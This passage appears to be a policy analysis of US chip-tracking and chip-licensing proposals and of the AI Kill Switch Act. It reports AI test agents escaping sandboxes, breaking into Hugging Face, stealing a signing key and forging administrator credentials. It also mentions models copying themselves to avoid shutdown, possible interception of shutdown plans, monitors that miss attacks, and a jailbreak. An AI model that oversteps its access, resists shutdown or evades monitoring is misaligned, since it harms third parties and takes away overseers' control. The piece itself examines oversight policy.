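The industry also objects that the technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the Act's sponsors, disputed this in an interview with MIT Technology Review on November 12. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that NVIDIA's representatives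 responded in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm the account.

Foster's story matters less now that NVIDIA is making some customers use a tool that it says verifies location. The association would find it hard to keep arguing that checks on cooperative customers are infeasible. The use of Fleet Intelligence so far doesn't show whether the checks would work against owners who try to defeat them, because customers have mostly chosen to take part. Infobae also reports a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that delay checks were the cheapest of the Act's options.

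China's government worries that location features could serve as back doors. When lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add the Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Transformer notes that Nvidia has a commercial reason to take suspicions about back doors seriously, because foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

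A delay check like the one described above would not let Washington disable a Chinese data center. Buyers can inspect NVIDIA's open-source agent to see what it sends, but they can't inspect the firmware underneath it. It is more reasonable to fear that these checks could later lead to a licensing system. Once chips regularly send their identity to an outside server, a government has part of what it would need for such a system, and one of the Act's sponsors wants to add the remaining parts.

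### Foster's plan for licenses

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted from the start both to track chips and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described a plan to do both shortly before the House bill appeared in May 2025. The Act kept only the tracking. In the November interview, Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before they could connect.

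The effect of the check depends on what "connect" means. If the check only controls access to a network, a smuggled chip could still run on its own, or perhaps in a private group of chips where the rule was not applied. If the chip cannot start without a license, as in the 2025 plan, the holder of a smuggled chip would have to obtain or forge one. Foster has not published a text, and reports of the interview do not cover who would issue the licenses or how often a chip would have to renew them.

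Location checks would make such licenses harder to abuse. Before signing each license, the authority could require a fresh reply from the chip, sent from within 200 kilometers of the approved site. This would catch a front company that was forwarding licenses to smuggled chips, provided that the chips' attestation keys were secure. A chip that stopped answering would also not get another license, even if no inspector looked for it.

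Lawful owners would bear more of the risk if a chip's license depended on a landmark server's measurement. If a landmark server fails today, officials can't check the location of some chips for a few hours, but the chips keep working. With such a license, a long enough failure would stop every chip that relied on the server, and an attacker could do the same by delaying the replies by a few milliseconds. An authority would need several landmarks in each region and another way to approve a chip when the landmarks disagreed.

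## The AI Kill Switch Act: a government order sent to a company

Under Foster's plan, each chip would need a license to run. Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company running AI models on those chips to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. The order would pass through officials, lawyers and engineers, and the company would throttle the system with its own controls.

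### The breach behind the bill

Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. It ran the models as agents inside isolated virtual machines. Some agents that got stuck exchanged messages through a shared software store, used the store to reach the internet, and searched other companies' systems for answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have.

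OpenAI could have stopped the tests much earlier if the right people had understood what was happening. One team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not recognize the significance. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and the company began stopping the test runs that day. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

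On July 13 the agents also stole the software store's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. By July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried to prevent a shutdown, but a model with that access might be able to interfere with the controls a company would use to shut it down.

### How an order would travel

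The bill would cover companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a model launched in 2026 until 2027, because it earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary would update the definitions every year and could close that gap.

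The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident" has happened outside structured testing. The incident could be unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Interference with a lawful instruction to shut down also counts. Blocking one order would therefore give the Secretary grounds for another, but somebody would first have to notice the interference, and the second order would go to the same company.

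The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order action in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | Company | 15 days after learning of it |
| Decide, consult and issue the order | Secretary | None |
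| Carry out the order and confirm | Company | "As soon as practicable" |
| Verify by audit, inspection or similar means | Secretary | None |
| Ask for reconsideration | Company | 48 hours after the order |
| Answer that request | Secretary | 5 days; no answer means no |
| Ask a federal appeals court for review | Company | 60 days after the order |

OpenAI found the link between its models and the breach on July 20, so under this timetable its report could have come as late as August 4. The Secretary could act sooner on other information, such as Hugging Face's public notice of July 16. Even so, this process suits an incident that lasts for days better than one that does its damage in an hour.

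Like a receipt from a chip, the company's confirmation may never arrive. The duty to audit begins when the company confirms, so without a confirmation the Secretary would have to open an investigation under a separate power in the bill.

The bill is less definite about throttling than its sponsors suggest. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says companies would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill itself requires them to be able to stop a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It puts slowing a model's output or reducing its share of computing power in a separate list of measures that the Secretary must consider requiring. If the final rules left throttling out, the Secretary could still order a slowdown, but a company might have no way to carry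 it out short of a shutdown.

### A company can refuse

Unlike a chip that receives a valid stop order, a company can refuse to obey, and the bill relies on fines of up to $20 million a day to discourage refusal. (Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day.) A company that only just met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the maximum fine would be roughly 15 times that. A company earning, say, $100 million a day from its system would lose a fifth of that income, which it might accept for a few days while it fought the order. The Secretary could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

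A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the order would stand. A violation caused by a technical defect wouldn't count if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency might therefore pay nothing if it repaired the control in time. Regular tests would make such a failure less likely, but the bill doesn't specifically require them.

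### The order that Anthropic obeyed

The government has already used export control law to halt AI models by letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a Commerce Department order that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. The order required the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, Anthropic had earlier refused a request to fix a weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw the model.

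The letter shows that a legal order can work quickly on a company that has just turned down a request. But the order affected much more than its wording covered, because Anthropic had no control that could carry it out exactly. An order to slow one dangerous use of a model could also affect other uses if the company had no control precise enough to target it.

The two sides also disputed whether the order was justified. According to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026), officials acted after learning of a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that would let Fable 5 produce code for cyberattacks. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and worked on other models too. Confirming that the letter was authentic could not have settled this dispute.

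Lieu's posted text of H.R. 9917, dated ten days before the bill's introduction, contains no procedure for proving that an order is genuine. It doesn't mention signatures, and the word "hardware" appears only in the definition of an AI system. A company's lawyers could check an order by telephoning the department on a number they already had. The call would serve much the same purpose as a nonce, because the department would have to give a fresh answer.

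A forged letter might still succeed for a few hours on a Friday evening, because the company faces a daily fine and must act as soon as practicable. It would probably do less harm than a forged order to chips, because staff might notice something odd and could restart the service once they learned the letter was forged. The department could reduce the risk further by signing its orders digitally or requiring the company to call back to confirm them.

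Interception is a more unusual risk: a model with access to its developer's internal messages might read about a shutdown before the engineers began it. During the July breach, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. The bill doesn't depend on secrecy, though, since the company must tell users about the order.

### Copies on other people's chips

In the July breach, an order to OpenAI to stop the models could have stopped the agents. They had taken over servers at Hugging Face, but the models directing the agents ran on OpenAI's systems. Any programs the agents had left on Hugging Face's servers might have kept running.

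The order would do much less about a model that had copied itself elsewhere. In the sponsors' announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says models in controlled tests have tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid a shutdown. The bill counts a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, but a developer can't switch off a stolen copy on somebody else's machine, or a downloaded copy of a model it published for anyone to use. A company that only rents out chips doesn't seem to be covered, so the Secretary apparently couldn't use this authority to make a data center cut the electricity.

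Chip licenses could limit such copies if enough of the world's accelerators required them, since a hidden copy would still need licensed chips. The bill's advantage is that its order path could be in place within months, because the department would have 90 days to write the rules and nobody would have to replace a chip.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI responded to the breach with a faster internal process for triggering a pause, which it first set out in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a concern. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, so the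 pause should come within about an hour of the concern surfacing (calculated here).

Under this rule, the activity has to stop if the investigation produces no answer. This matters when the evidence is confusing, as it was in July. But the rule exists only in instructions to staff. If the page never arrives, or everyone who receives it does nothing, the activity continues, just as it would if a stop order were blocked. An automatic pause that a person could cancel would be safer, though a false alarm at night might then halt days of work.

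OpenAI says its goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. In a September 2 letter, it told two House Democrats that engineers were building this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI did not give them the logs of the July breach.

The rule applies to training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the more advanced Astra class, it also covers other tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires extra computing equal to about 20 percent of the computing being monitored. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times.

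### The arguments over the bill

Lieu and Moran argue that no law requires the developers of powerful models to keep a working way to stop those models. They cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, says customers will trust AI with more important work if its developers can stop it. The basic requirement seems reasonable, since any company running such a system would want to be able to shut it down.

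The bill might not apply to either the Hugging Face breach or the problem with Anthropic's models, though its sponsors say it addresses both. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* points out that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing, which is where the breach began. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. The bill fits Anthropic's case even less well, because the emergency power requires an incident that has occurred, and a tester's jailbreak only reveals a weakness.

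A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would avoid both problems. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend even the internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." Since August 2, the European Commission has had a related power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market.

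CyberScoop mainly objects that a mandatory kill switch is a back door that attackers will find. This is a stronger argument against remote control of chips than against H.R. 9917, which gives the government no technical access to a company's systems. An intruder might misuse the company's own shutdown controls, but most cloud services have such controls anyway.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. The bill's timetable supports his view. He also warns that companies may do the minimum the rules require, that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and that officials could abuse a power over communications technology. Such abuse is a real danger because the bill defines lost control so broadly that a chatbot that ignored an instruction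 in a harmless conversation might technically qualify. The main limit in that case would be the requirement that the government's response be proportionate.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) likewise object, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare), that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who may use them, what they shut off and when. H.R. 9917 clearly specifies who may use the switch, but it leaves the Secretary a great deal of discretion over what to shut off and when.

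In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump has resisted measures that might hold back the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that kill switches were among the leading proposals for AI legislation and that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include.
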